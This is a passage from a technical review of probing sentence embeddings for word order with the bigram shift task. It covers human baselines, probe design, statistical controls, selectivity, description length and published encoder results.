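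Careless answers are common in such surveys, so the team added control sentences. Two of the authors had labelled 200 random sentences without seeing the answers, and the sentences on which they agreed became the controls. The team kept judgements only from participants who had rated at least 10 controls and got at least 90% of them right. This left an average of 12 judgements per sentence. The majority verdict matched the label for 98% of the sentences. In a parallel survey on coordination inversion, the figure was 85%, and filtering left an average of only 2.9 judgements per sentence.

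The missing 2% is probably due more to the sentences than to the readers. If each participant were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of 11 would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. More likely, readers agreed with one another and disagreed with the label, either because a swap left an acceptable sentence or because the original was already odd. If acceptable swaps account for the whole 2%, about 4% of the altered sentences read normally.

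Conneau and colleagues call their human scores "reasonable" upper bounds. A single unfiltered reader would probably score below the reported 98%. A probe could score higher, because it trains on 100,000 labelled examples and might learn that an acceptable but unusual order more often comes from a swap. Still, the 98% human score shows that the task has few wrong labels. An encoder that scores 70% or 80% has missed many swaps that readers find obvious.

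### Choosing an alteration

A full shuffle is a sensible first test even though it is easy to detect. If a probe can't detect it in the vectors of a trained transformer, the most likely cause is a mistake in the set-up. After that, which alteration to use depends on the research question.

| Question | Alteration | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vector hold any word order? | Full shuffle | A bag of vectors, which should score 50% |
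| Does it register a small local error? | Adjacent swap | Scores for short and long sentences |
| Does it reflect phrase structure? | Phrase swap | Swaps of equally long stretches that aren't phrases |
| Over what distance does order matter? | Block shuffles | Blocks of increasing size |
| Is rough position enough for the task? | Local scramble | The same task on intact sentences |
| Does it register how clauses fit together? | Clause inversion | Human judgements, since many results are acceptable |
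| Does it keep who did what to whom? | Role swap | The same nouns in their original roles, with the probe naming the role |

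## Training the probe and controlling the result

Once the sentences have been altered and encoded, detecting the changes is an ordinary classification problem. The accuracy depends on the classifier, the training data and luck as well as the vector, so a score of 70% is hard to interpret without a comparison.

### The standard probe

Conneau and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the sentence vector and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. The output layer combines the hidden units into a probability for each label. For each task, they tried 50, 100 and 200 hidden units, three rates of dropout (switching off a random share of units during training) and different penalties on large weights, then kept the settings that did best on the validation sentences.

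Conneau and colleagues also ran logistic regression, a linear probe. On bigram shift, the neural network probe outperformed it for all 21 trained encoders, by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points. For a BiLSTM with last-vector pooling trained to produce parse trees, the neural network probe scored 78.6% and logistic regression scored 74.9%. They concluded that a linear readout can extract most of the properties they tested.

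The choice of probe can still reverse a comparison between encoders. With the network probe, a BiLSTM with maximum pooling, trained to reproduce its input, scored 71.9%, against 70.6% for the same architecture with random weights. With logistic regression, the trained encoder scored 69.5% and the random one 70.3%. The more flexible probe does not always score higher. On an untrained BiLSTM with last-vector pooling, the network probe scored 49.8%, which is chance, while logistic regression scored 52.2%, which is unlikely to be luck.

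Conneau and colleagues favoured large training sets and networks because an encoder may store a property in a non-linear form. The argument for simple probes is that a powerful probe may learn the task itself. If the vector were just the text written as numbers, a large enough probe with enough labelled examples could learn English from them and detect nearly every swap, even though the encoder had done nothing.

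In *Vec2Sent*, Kerscher and Eger (2020) used an especially powerful probe, a recurrent network that writes out the whole sentence from its vector, and trained it on 1.4 million news sentences. It tended to recover words in the wrong order from averaged word vectors. For example, "the point is", followed by "i'm not sure", came back as "i'm sure, it is the point". They measured order by dividing the share of sentences recovered exactly by the share recovered with the right words in any order, which requires no altered sentences. But such a decoder learns English during training, so it can infer a likely order from the words alone, much as the word-pair probe of Adi and colleagues could.

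### Training size and type of classifier

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much the choice of classifier and training size changes the ranking of encoders. They tested seven encoders on nine English probing tasks, including bigram shift, with four types of classifier and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences.

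Logistic regression and the neural network gave the most similar scores for the seven encoders, with an average correlation of 0.79. Naive Bayes, which treats every number in the vector as separate evidence, correlated only weakly with either (0.20 and 0.24). Training size also affected the scores. For logistic regression, scores at two different sizes correlated at 0.81 on average, but at only 0.50 for the worst pair.

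Logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences agreed best with the other settings. The sizes that agreed least were 2,000 and 100,000, and 100,000 is the standard size for bigram shift. Some of this is expected, because the smallest and largest of the six sizes have fewer close neighbours to agree with. Eger and colleagues also warn against mistaking their "region of stability" for a "region of truth", and their averages cover nine tasks, so they don't show how stable bigram shift is by itself. It is sensible to train the probe at several sizes and report the whole curve, which takes little extra work once the vectors are stored.

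### Sampling error

The measured accuracy of a probe that guesses varies around 50%. If a probe's true accuracy is p and the test has n sentences, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At chance with 10,000 sentences, this is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point, so about 95% of guessing probes score between 49% and 51%. The 50.8% that Conneau and colleagues measured for averaged word vectors is 1.6 standard errors above chance. A guessing probe would score at least that far from 50% about one time in nine, so the result does not show that averaged vectors keep word order. If 20 encoders that keep no information about order are tested, on average one will score outside the range from 49% to 51%.

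Results from smaller tests need more caution. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, sampled only 1,200 sentences per class, arguing that the full datasets are far larger than statistical significance requires. That is reasonable for large differences, but even if all 2,400 sentences were used for testing, the standard error at chance would be 1 point, and a score of 52% would be unremarkable.

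When two encoders are tested on the same n sentences, only the sentences on which their probes disagree affect the comparison. If the first probe alone is right on b sentences and the second alone on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. The BiLSTM above scored 1.3 points higher than its untrained version with one probe and 0.8 points lower with the other. If the two encoders' probes disagreed on 2,000 of the 10,000 sentences in each comparison, the standard error would be 0.45 points, so the 1.3-point gain would be fairly solid, but the 0.8-point loss could be chance.

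Training adds randomness because a neural probe starts from random weights. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, therefore trained each probe 50 times and gave a 99% confidence interval for the average. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random altered sentence above a random intact one, which is 0.5 at chance. On bigram shift, averaged GloVe vectors scored 0.5017 ± 0.0021 and random vectors 0.4989 ± 0.0023, so the intervals overlap. These intervals include variation from training but not from the choice of test sentences. With 10,000 test sentences, that choice adds a standard error of about 0.006, which is more than the full width of either interval.

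### From accuracy to information

The probe's accuracy sets a minimum on how much information the vector contains about the label. This follows from Fano's inequality, which relates a predictor's error rate to the remaining uncertainty about the label.

1. In a balanced test the label Y is worth H(Y) = 1 bit.
2. If the probe errs with probability e, its prediction leaves at most h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits of uncertainty about the label.
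3. The probe computes its prediction from the vector V, so V leaves no more uncertainty than the prediction does.
4. The information that V carries about the label is therefore I(Y; V) ≥ 1 − h(e).

| Encoder | Accuracy | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 50.8% | 0.0002 bits |
| Best untrained encoder | 70.6% | 0.13 bits |
| Best trained encoder | 83.6% | 0.36 bits |

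An accuracy of 70.6% guarantees only about an eighth of a bit of information about the label, though the vector may hold much more. For example, a probe that gives the correct label a probability of 1 for about 41.2% of the sentences, and gives both labels equal probability for the rest, also scores 70.6% but extracts 0.41 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses a bound that takes the probe's confidence into account, so it can distinguish this probe from one that extracts less information at the same accuracy. The bound is H(Y) minus the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. On enough test data, this is again a minimum for the information in the vector.

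The bigram shift label is a single bit, but specifying the order of twelve different words takes log₂(12!), or about 29 bits. Even a perfect score on bigram shift would therefore account for only a small part of the information in a sentence's word order.

### Baselines

Conneau and colleagues ran the same task on several inputs that lack some of the information in the sentence.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | What it checks |
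|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 50.6% | Whether altered sentences differ in length |
| Counts of single words | 49.5% | Whether they differ in vocabulary |
| Averaged fastText vectors | 50.8% | Whether the encoders' input vectors give the label away without order |
| Counts of neighbouring word pairs | 63.8% | How many swaps show up as unusual pairs |
| Encoders with random weights | 49.8% to 70.6% | How much comes from the architecture alone |

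The first three scores are at chance, as they should be. The other two matter more because they are not at chance, which changes how to interpret every other score on the task.

Some swaps create rare word pairs, such as "my Eve" and "Eve Christmas" in "This is my Eve Christmas", an example from Eger and colleagues. Other swapped sentences, such as "What you are doing out there?", contain only common pairs. The classifier that scored 63.8% could learn which pairs are suspicious only from the 100,000 training sentences, and many pairs in the test sentences will not have occurred there. A classifier using pair counts from a much larger corpus would probably do better. So 63.8% is a low estimate of the accuracy possible with a vector that only records unusual word pairs, and an encoder that scores 65% may capture no grammar beyond that.

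The result for random weights is more surprising, but a recurrent network mixes word position into its state even without training. Suppose each state is the current word's vector plus half the previous state. With the earlier toy vectors dog = (3, 0), bit = (3, 3) and man = (0, 3), "dog bit man" ends in the state man + bit/2 + dog/4 = (2.25, 4.5), and "man bit dog" ends in (4.5, 2.25). A random matrix works in the same way as the factor of one half, because a word k steps back has been multiplied by the matrix k times. Conneau and colleagues call this "a form of positional encoding".

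Position alone doesn't show which word orders are normal, but a probe can learn this from 100,000 labels. The fastText vectors also help by placing similar words close together. Pair counts treat "my Eve" and "his Eve" as unrelated, whereas a probe on vectors can generalise from one to the other. This is probably why the random BiLSTM with maximum pooling, at 70.6%, beats the pair counts. With last-vector pooling, the random BiLSTM stays at or close to chance, probably because an untrained LSTM keeps only about half of its old state at each step. After ten more words, less than a thousandth of an early swap's effect would remain. The random baseline must therefore have the same architecture and pooling as the encoder it checks.

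The random encoder's score of 70.6% is evidence that its vector holds word order. It is also the baseline for testing whether training taught an encoder anything about order, and one of the trained encoders with the same architecture scores below it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing a probe on an encoder with random weights shows what the probe can do without a trained encoder. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can do by memorising. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the vector of one word in context and predicts one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No encoder can have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its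 tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, a BiLSTM language model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on real tags. Using less training data and penalising large weights also raised selectivity, but dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not do so reliably. Selectivity also changed the comparison of layers, because with a linear probe, ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than the first but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the first layer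 relies more on recognising the word.

This method doesn't carry over directly to bigram shift, where each label belongs to a whole sentence, because sentences, unlike words, rarely appear in both the training and test data. If each sentence gets its own random label, nothing learned in training helps on the test, so every probe scores 50% and selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus 50 points.

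Shuffled labels are still useful for checking the procedure. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes a control in which the experimenters randomly permuted the labels, retrained the probe, and averaged over ten repetitions. On bigram shift, accuracy clearly above or below 50% would point to a fault, such as duplicate sentences that kept the same label in both the training and test sets.

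A more informative control keeps one suspected cue and removes the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes on a model's internal states at different positions in its written reasoning. The probes predict whether inserting a state into another run will work, which it does more often for states from early positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps position as informative as before and removes every other cue. All 50 main probes beat the second control. For bigram shift, the experimenter could shuffle labels among sentences of equal length. If the probe still scored above 50%, the labels would be predictable from length.

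Random labels can measure memorising only if they are attached to something that recurs. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, attach them to pairs and triples of words when the real task concerns word sequences. This suits tests of word order such as bigram shift, where word pairs contain evidence of a swap that single words don't. An experimenter could give every word pair a random label and then give each sentence the label of its opening pair, since openings such as "he was" recur often in novels. A probe that does well on this task can read pairs from the sentence vector and memorise their labels.

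Even for single words, a high control score is not always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts the language model itself. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. A probe can learn random tags only if the representation makes words easy to recognise, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same would be true of the control with opening pairs.

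### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea of deliberately using a weaker probe. If the aim is to measure how much information a vector carries about a property, every probe gives a lower bound and the best probe gives the highest one, so choosing a weaker probe only makes the estimate worse. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or whether the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task only from information in its input.

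"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" agrees that probe scores need a baseline and proposes a control function, which removes some information from the representation. The gain is the information in the full representation minus the information in the reduced one. For parts of speech, the control replaced each contextual vector from BERT with a fixed vector for the same word. BERT's vectors gave the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages, which suggests that the word alone provides most of the information about its part of speech. For a sentence vector, the natural control is a bag of word vectors, but swapping words doesn't change the bag, so the gain on bigram shift is all the information the probe finds. Subtracting the information that word pairs provide would be a harder test.

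Pimentel and colleagues also acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that a representation contains exactly as much information as its sentence if no two sentences ever receive the same one. Computing the representation can't add information, and an unlimited probe could work out which sentence it came from, so none is lost. The proof concerns BERT's full list of word vectors and ignores rounding, but the reasoning applies to any single sentence vector that is different for every sentence. It fails for a bag of vectors. For most other encoders, it is almost trivially true that the vector holds word order, and the scores measure how easily a probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a definition of ease of extraction.

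Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. But they show that selecting probes by control tasks and by control functions involves the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and that the two criteria largely agree in experiments.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be predicted from sentence vectors. In their setup, a sender has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. The measure is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to know every label. The sender needs fewer bits when the vectors make the labels easier to predict.

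In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes, since nobody has learned anything yet. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on all blocks up to i. Voita and Titov placed the block boundaries at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling up to 100% of the data.

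The alternative, called the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed for the labels given those weights. It requires a special kind of probe, whereas the online code needs only an ordinary one trained repeatedly. In their experiments, the two codes gave similar results.

Description length could separate cases that were hard to tell apart by accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, so selectivity was negative. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, so the probe could memorise the random tags, but only with far more effort. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. In a separate comparison on part-of-speech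 tagging, a trained ELMo and one with random upper layers differed by 2.1 points in accuracy (97.8% against 95.7%), but the code for the one with random layers was about 50% longer.

This is the easiest of these methods to transfer to whole sentences, because it doesn't depend on words recurring. With 100,000 balanced training sentences, sending the labels uncompressed takes 100,000 bits. A bag of vectors should save nothing, and may need more bits if the probe becomes overconfident. Suppose the probes for two encoders reach the same final accuracy, but after 25,000 sentences one needs 0.68 bits per label and the other 0.80. Sending the next 25,000 labels then takes 17,000 bits for the first encoder and 20,000 for the second, a difference that final accuracy would not show. The most useful comparison for bigram shift is between a trained encoder and the same encoder with random weights, since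 with random weights the probe has to learn normal word order from the labels.

### Probing with noise

Klubička and Kelleher tested whether a vector stores a property in its direction, its norm, or both. They removed the information in the direction by replacing the vector's numbers with random ones, scaled to keep the original norm. They removed the information in the norm by giving the vector a random norm while keeping its direction. They then retrained the probe and compared its score with the scores for intact vectors and for completely random ones.

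The method works on any vector, so it needs no change for sentence-level labels, and bigram shift was one of its ten tasks. Averaged GloVe vectors held no information about bigram shift to remove. Their norm alone carried some information about sentence length, with an AUC of 0.548, which fits the finding of Adi and colleagues that the norm of an averaged vector shrinks as sentences get longer. For averaged BERT vectors, Klubička and Kelleher conclude that the norm helps to encode "contextual incongruity", their term for bigram shift and the task with a replaced noun or verb. Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare sentence vectors, ignores the norm, so an experimenter who wants to know what a search engine could detect should scale all vectors to the same norm before training the probe.

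### Recent practice

Selectivity has become the usual control for probes on words. Wang and colleagues train linear probes with three random seeds and report selectivity instead of raw accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's random tags to part-of-speech data. Description length is less common, though *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) draws on it.

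Researchers disagree about how strong a probe should be. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran linear and non-linear probes on the word vectors of Llama models and BERT, and reported the non-linear results in the main text because they were higher. They added control tasks with random labels after a reviewer asked for them.

Selectivity can't replace the other baselines, because a probe can be highly selective against random labels and still detect swaps only through unusual word pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but that inference is too strong for word order.

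### Reading a table of results

Suppose a researcher tests a BiLSTM with maximum pooling on 10,000 sentences, half of which have two adjacent words swapped. Pair counts from the text score 64.1%. This figure and the results below are invented.

| Input and labels | Logistic regression | Network, 100 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of vectors | 50.4% | 50.9% |
| Encoder with random weights | 66.0% | 67.1% |
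| Trained encoder | 74.2% | 77.8% |
| Trained encoder, random label for each opening pair | 58.0% | 69.5% |

The bag of vectors scores within two standard errors of chance with both probes, so there is no sign of a leak in the data. The trained encoder beats the random one by 8.2 points with logistic regression and 10.7 with the network. Both gaps are many times the sampling error, so training has made swaps easier to detect with either probe. The trained encoder also clearly outperforms the pair counts, although counts from a larger corpus might close some of that gap.

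The network's extra 3.6 points on the trained encoder are harder to interpret. Under Pimentel and colleagues' argument, the whole gain counts, and it raises the guaranteed information from 0.18 to 0.24 bits. But the network is also much better at memorising arbitrary labels for word pairs, so its selectivity is 8.3 points, compared with 16.2 for logistic regression. Some of its advantage may come from learning which pairs are suspicious. The researcher should report both scores, and rely on a ranking of encoders only if it holds for both probes.

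Testing the probe, without retraining, on alterations it has never seen can help show what it has learned. Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, did this for the pattern in expressions such as "word for word", using only examples with "to", such as "room to room". They trained logistic regression on BERT's vector for the word "to" to separate real examples from lookalikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic". No noun occurred in both training and test data. The probe passed 90% by the fifth layer, against about 68% for fixed GloVe vectors of the nouns. A control with a random label for each noun stayed near chance, but if it used the same split, this result was almost inevitable, because no label learned in training would apply to a test noun.

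They then gave the probe altered versions, such as "to room room" and "room room to". In the first three layers, it often accepted them as real examples, which suggests that it was relying on the words rather than their order. It rejected them most often at the ninth layer. Two of the four alterations also dropped a noun, so they changed more than order. Since the right answer was always "no", a probe that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so such a test needs to be reported with the results for intact sentences.

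The researcher with the BiLSTM could do the same with the logistic regression probe, using 5,000 sentences of each kind.

| Test sentences | Share the probe calls "altered" |
|---|---|
| Intact | 25.0% |
| Adjacent swap, as in training | 73.4% |
| Swap of two words with one word between them | 71.0% |
| Full shuffle | 94.0% |
| Clause inversion | 29.0% |
| Role swap | 25.5% |

The first two rows, 75.0% and 73.4%, average to the 74.2% reported earlier. The probe detects the wider swap almost as well as the adjacent swap it was trained on, so it has learned something more general than the exact form of an adjacent swap. This still doesn't show whether it detects broken grammar or odd word pairs, because the wider swap creates odd pairs too. Clause inversion raises the share by 4 points over intact sentences, which is more than four standard errors. The effect is small, as expected, because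 inversion breaks only two pairs of neighbouring words.

For the role swap, the half-point difference is within sampling error. The vector may still encode who did what to whom, since a role swap leaves nothing odd for this probe to detect.

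## What recurrent and convolutional encoders detected

In 2018, Conneau and colleagues tested three encoder designs on bigram shift, each with random weights and after training on seven different tasks. Transformers have since replaced these encoders, but the experiment still helps explain where sensitivity to a swap comes from because it varied architecture and training task separately.

### The encoders and their scores

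Two of the designs use a BiLSTM with two layers of 512 units. One uses last-vector pooling and the other uses maximum pooling. The third is a convolutional network with position encodings added to its input, learned gates that filter each layer's output, and maximum pooling. All three use the same fastText word vectors, which stay fixed during training.

In six of the seven training tasks, a decoder generates a sequence from the sentence vector. The sequence is the input sentence, its translation into French, German or Finnish, its parse tree as a string of brackets and grammatical labels, or the next sentence of a novel (the skip-thought task). In the seventh task, natural language inference, a classifier predicts from the vectors of two sentences whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

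| Training task | BiLSTM, last vector | BiLSTM, maximum | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 49.8% | 70.6% | 62.0% |
| Copying the sentence | 62.0% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Translation into French | 62.3% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Translation into German | 60.6% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| Translation into Finnish | 58.8% | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| Parse trees | 78.6% | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Next sentence | 60.1% | 73.8% | 73.4% |
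| Inference | 54.5% | 65.1% | 70.7% |

Even the best encoder gets 16.4% of the sentences wrong, about eight times the error rate of the human majority verdict.

In their conference talk, Conneau and colleagues reported averages over the seven training tasks of 73% for the convolutional network, 72.9% for the BiLSTM with maximum pooling and 62.4% for the BiLSTM with last-vector pooling. The convolutional network has about 12 million parameters and the BiLSTM about 4 million, so the nearly equal averages of the first two don't show that the designs are equally efficient. The 62.0% for the untrained convolutional network is uncertain because all but one of its scores on the suite are identical for the neural network probe and logistic regression, probably because of a copying error.

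### Why pooling matters

Maximum pooling beats last-vector pooling by 20.8 points when the BiLSTM is untrained and by 10 to 14 points after most kinds of training. Last-vector pooling requires the network to carry any trace of a swap to the end of the sentence, while maximum pooling lets the states next to the swap contribute directly to the sentence vector. If every word in a 12-word sentence supplied an equal share of the maxima, the two swapped words would supply a sixth of the vector.

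After training on parse trees, the gap shrinks to 3.5 points. The low scores after other kinds of training therefore don't reflect a fixed limit on what the last vector can hold. The network can learn to carry the information through to the last vector if the training task rewards this.

### How much comes from the architecture

Conneau and colleagues were struck by the untrained BiLSTM's 70.6%. They concluded that the architecture must have "priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations", meaning built-in tendencies that help even before training.

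*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) provides independent evidence that an untrained LSTM mixes each word with its neighbours. It reports that classifiers can identify neighbouring words from the states of LSTMs with random weights. Lower layers hold relatively more information about close neighbours, and upper layers hold relatively more about distant ones. A classifier using these states also assigned detailed grammatical categories to words with about 85% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for always choosing each word's most common category.

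The size of the effect on bigram shift is much less certain. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) tested several encoders with random weights on the same task, using logistic regression. Its untrained BiLSTM with maximum pooling scored 55.2%, whereas Conneau and colleagues had measured 70.3% with the same kind of probe. Sampling error can't explain a gap of 15 points. The two networks differed in several ways, including their word vectors (the later work used GloVe), but it isn't clear that any of these differences would matter so much.

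A fault in the pooling is another possible cause. Programs usually process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros. If maximum pooling includes these zeros, it replaces every negative maximum with zero, so a sentence's vector depends on the other sentences in its batch. Wieting and Kiela found that the published results for InferSent, the inference-trained BiLSTM, had used such pooling, which raised scores on some downstream tasks.

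Wieting and Kiela didn't test whether pooling over the zeros affects bigram shift, and the evidence that it distorted the 2018 scores is mixed. On the task of spotting a replaced noun or verb, Conneau and colleagues' untrained BiLSTM scored 73.3%, although they had remarked that information about position shouldn't help there. Wieting and Kiela's scored 49.7%, which is chance level. On customer reviews, however, pooling over the zeros raised Wieting and Kiela's untrained BiLSTM from 78.7% to 84.0%, while Conneau and colleagues reported 78.2% for theirs, close to the score with correct pooling.

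Recurrent encoders with random weights record some word order. Wieting and Kiela's best untrained encoder on bigram shift reached 62.9%. It was an echo state network, a random recurrent network whose settings control, among other things, how quickly the influence of earlier words fades. An encoder without recurrence, which pools random projections of the word vectors, scored 49.8%. But scores for untrained recurrent encoders with maximum pooling range from 55% to 71% across the two studies, so a random baseline is informative only if it uses the same code, word vectors and settings as the trained encoder.

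### What the training task demands

Training on parse trees gives the highest score for every design, by 8 to 16 points over the next best task. To write a parse tree, the decoder needs the grammatical categories of the words in the right order. Swapping "old dog" to "dog old" changes that order from adjective-noun to noun-adjective. There are only a few dozen categories, so a probe can learn which sequences of them are unusual from far fewer examples than it would need for individual words. This is probably why parse training helps so much.

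Copying a sentence also requires keeping its word order, but training on copying raises the score of the BiLSTM with maximum pooling by only 1.3 points. A copying network has to store whatever it receives, so it does not need to distinguish normal from abnormal order.

Translation requires both word order and some grammar, and encoders trained on it scored between 58.8% and 73.7%. Conneau and colleagues chose French, German and Finnish because they differ from English to different degrees, but the choice of language had no consistent effect. French gave the highest score of the three for both BiLSTMs and the lowest for the convolutional network. On most of the probing tasks, scores levelled off early in training while the translations kept improving, so later gains in translation did little to make the probed properties easier to recover from the vector.

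Training on text similar to the test sentences doesn't seem to have helped much either. The next-sentence encoders were trained on novels from the same collection as the test sentences, while the translation encoders were trained on European Parliament proceedings. With maximum pooling, the next-sentence BiLSTM scored 73.8% and the French translation BiLSTM scored 73.7%.

### Why inference training adds so little

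Both BiLSTMs score lowest when trained on inference. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, traced this weakness to the training data. They examined SNLI, one of the two datasets that Conneau and colleagues used, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs. A third of all the pairs are contradictions, but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the most words in common are. A model can therefore do well by treating shared words as a sign that one sentence implies the other.

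Dasgupta and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI, where it reached 84.8%, and then tested it on comparisons. In one part of the test, half of the pairs were contradictions that used the same words in a different order, such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The other half were identical sentences, which imply each other. InferSent classified most pairs of both kinds as implications and scored 50.4%. A classifier on averaged word vectors scored exactly 50%.

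They then trained the same architecture from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs. Its accuracy on a wider set of comparisons, including sentences with "less" and "not", rose from 45% to over 99%, and it still scored about 85% on SNLI. The architecture could use word order, but training on SNLI alone had done little to require it.

The comparison test measures the encoder and its classifier together, so InferSent's vectors could encode word order that the classifier did not use. Ettinger and colleagues' probe recovered noun-verb order from InferSent's vectors in most cases.

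Inference training seems to add little sensitivity to swaps in a BiLSTM, but it is doubtful that it removes any. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the score of the BiLSTM with maximum pooling from 70.6% to 65.1% but raised the convolutional network's from 62.0% to 70.7%. In Wieting and Kiela's experiments, InferSent scored 57.3%, slightly above the 55.2% of their untrained BiLSTM.

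### The shared parser

The parse-trained encoders may owe their success to the way the tasks were labelled. Conneau and colleagues used the Stanford parser, a program that analyses grammar automatically, both to produce the training trees and to label five of the probing tasks, including the tense of the main verb and the number of its subject. On four of these five, the parse-trained encoders scored above the estimated human limit, which means that they had learned to reproduce the parser's mistakes. Conneau and colleagues therefore call the high scores on these tasks "probably an artifact".

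Copying a parser's errors can't explain the result on bigram shift, because a sentence is labelled "altered" if the experimenters swapped two of its words, regardless of how a parser would analyse it. The scores on bigram shift also stay well below the human level.

The parser still helped legitimately by supplying grammatical labels during training, so the 83.6% is evidence of what an encoder can learn from those labels. It doesn't show that an encoder would learn as much from plain text.

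### ELMo and other encoders of 2018

Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018) provided evidence about plain text in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*. They ran the suite on publicly available encoders, using a neural network probe with 50 hidden units.

| Encoder | Numbers in the vector | Bigram shift |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, all layers, larger corpus | 3,072 | 85.2% |
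| ELMo, all layers | 3,072 | 84.3% |
| ELMo, top layer only | 1,024 | 81.2% |
| Skip-thought | 4,800 | 70.2% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, transformer | 512 | 60.5% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, averaging | 512 | 60.2% |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 56.6% |
| Averaged fastText | 300 | 50.3% |
| Several kinds of average, joined | 3,600 | 50.1% |
| Averaged GloVe | 300 | 49.5% |
| Averaged word2vec | 300 | 40.9% |

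The word2vec score is almost certainly a mistake. It is 18 standard errors below chance, which guessing can't produce, and logistic regression on the same vectors gave 50.4%.

ELMo, trained without any grammatical labels, slightly outscored the best parse-trained encoder. It is a BiLSTM that learned to predict each word from the words before or after it. Perone and colleagues, who averaged its states over the words of each sentence, attribute its lead to this training, because predicting the next word requires learning which words normally follow one another. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* gives some support for this explanation. Using the states of a language model trained on a million sentences, a classifier assigned detailed grammatical categories with 92.5% accuracy, against 90.1% for a comparable translation model.

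The amount of training text and the size of the vector are less convincing explanations. ELMo's larger training corpus has about 5.5 billion words and punctuation marks, roughly seven times as many as the smaller one, but using it raises the score by less than a point. InferSent scores 25 points lower than ELMo's top layer, even though its vector is four times as long.

Google's Universal Sentence Encoder has two versions. One is a transformer, and the other averages the vectors of single words and of neighbouring word pairs, then passes the average through a further network. The proof about bags of vectors doesn't apply to the averaging version, because a swap changes the word pairs, but this version can't register order beyond neighbouring words. It scores almost the same as the transformer, which scores 60.5%, and both score below a simple classifier on word-pair counts, which scores 63.8%.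 The transformer's score is therefore no evidence that its vector holds more than a partial record of which words were adjacent.

### Word order and practical use

Conneau and colleagues also tested their encoders on SentEval, a collection of downstream tasks such as sentiment classification and similarity scoring. The table compares the BiLSTM with maximum pooling to averaged fastText vectors. Word content is the 1,000-word task, and the last column is the correlation with human similarity judgements, multiplied by 100.

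| Training task | Bigram shift | Word content | Film-review sentiment | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged fastText | 50.8% | 91.6% | 78.2% | 70.2 |
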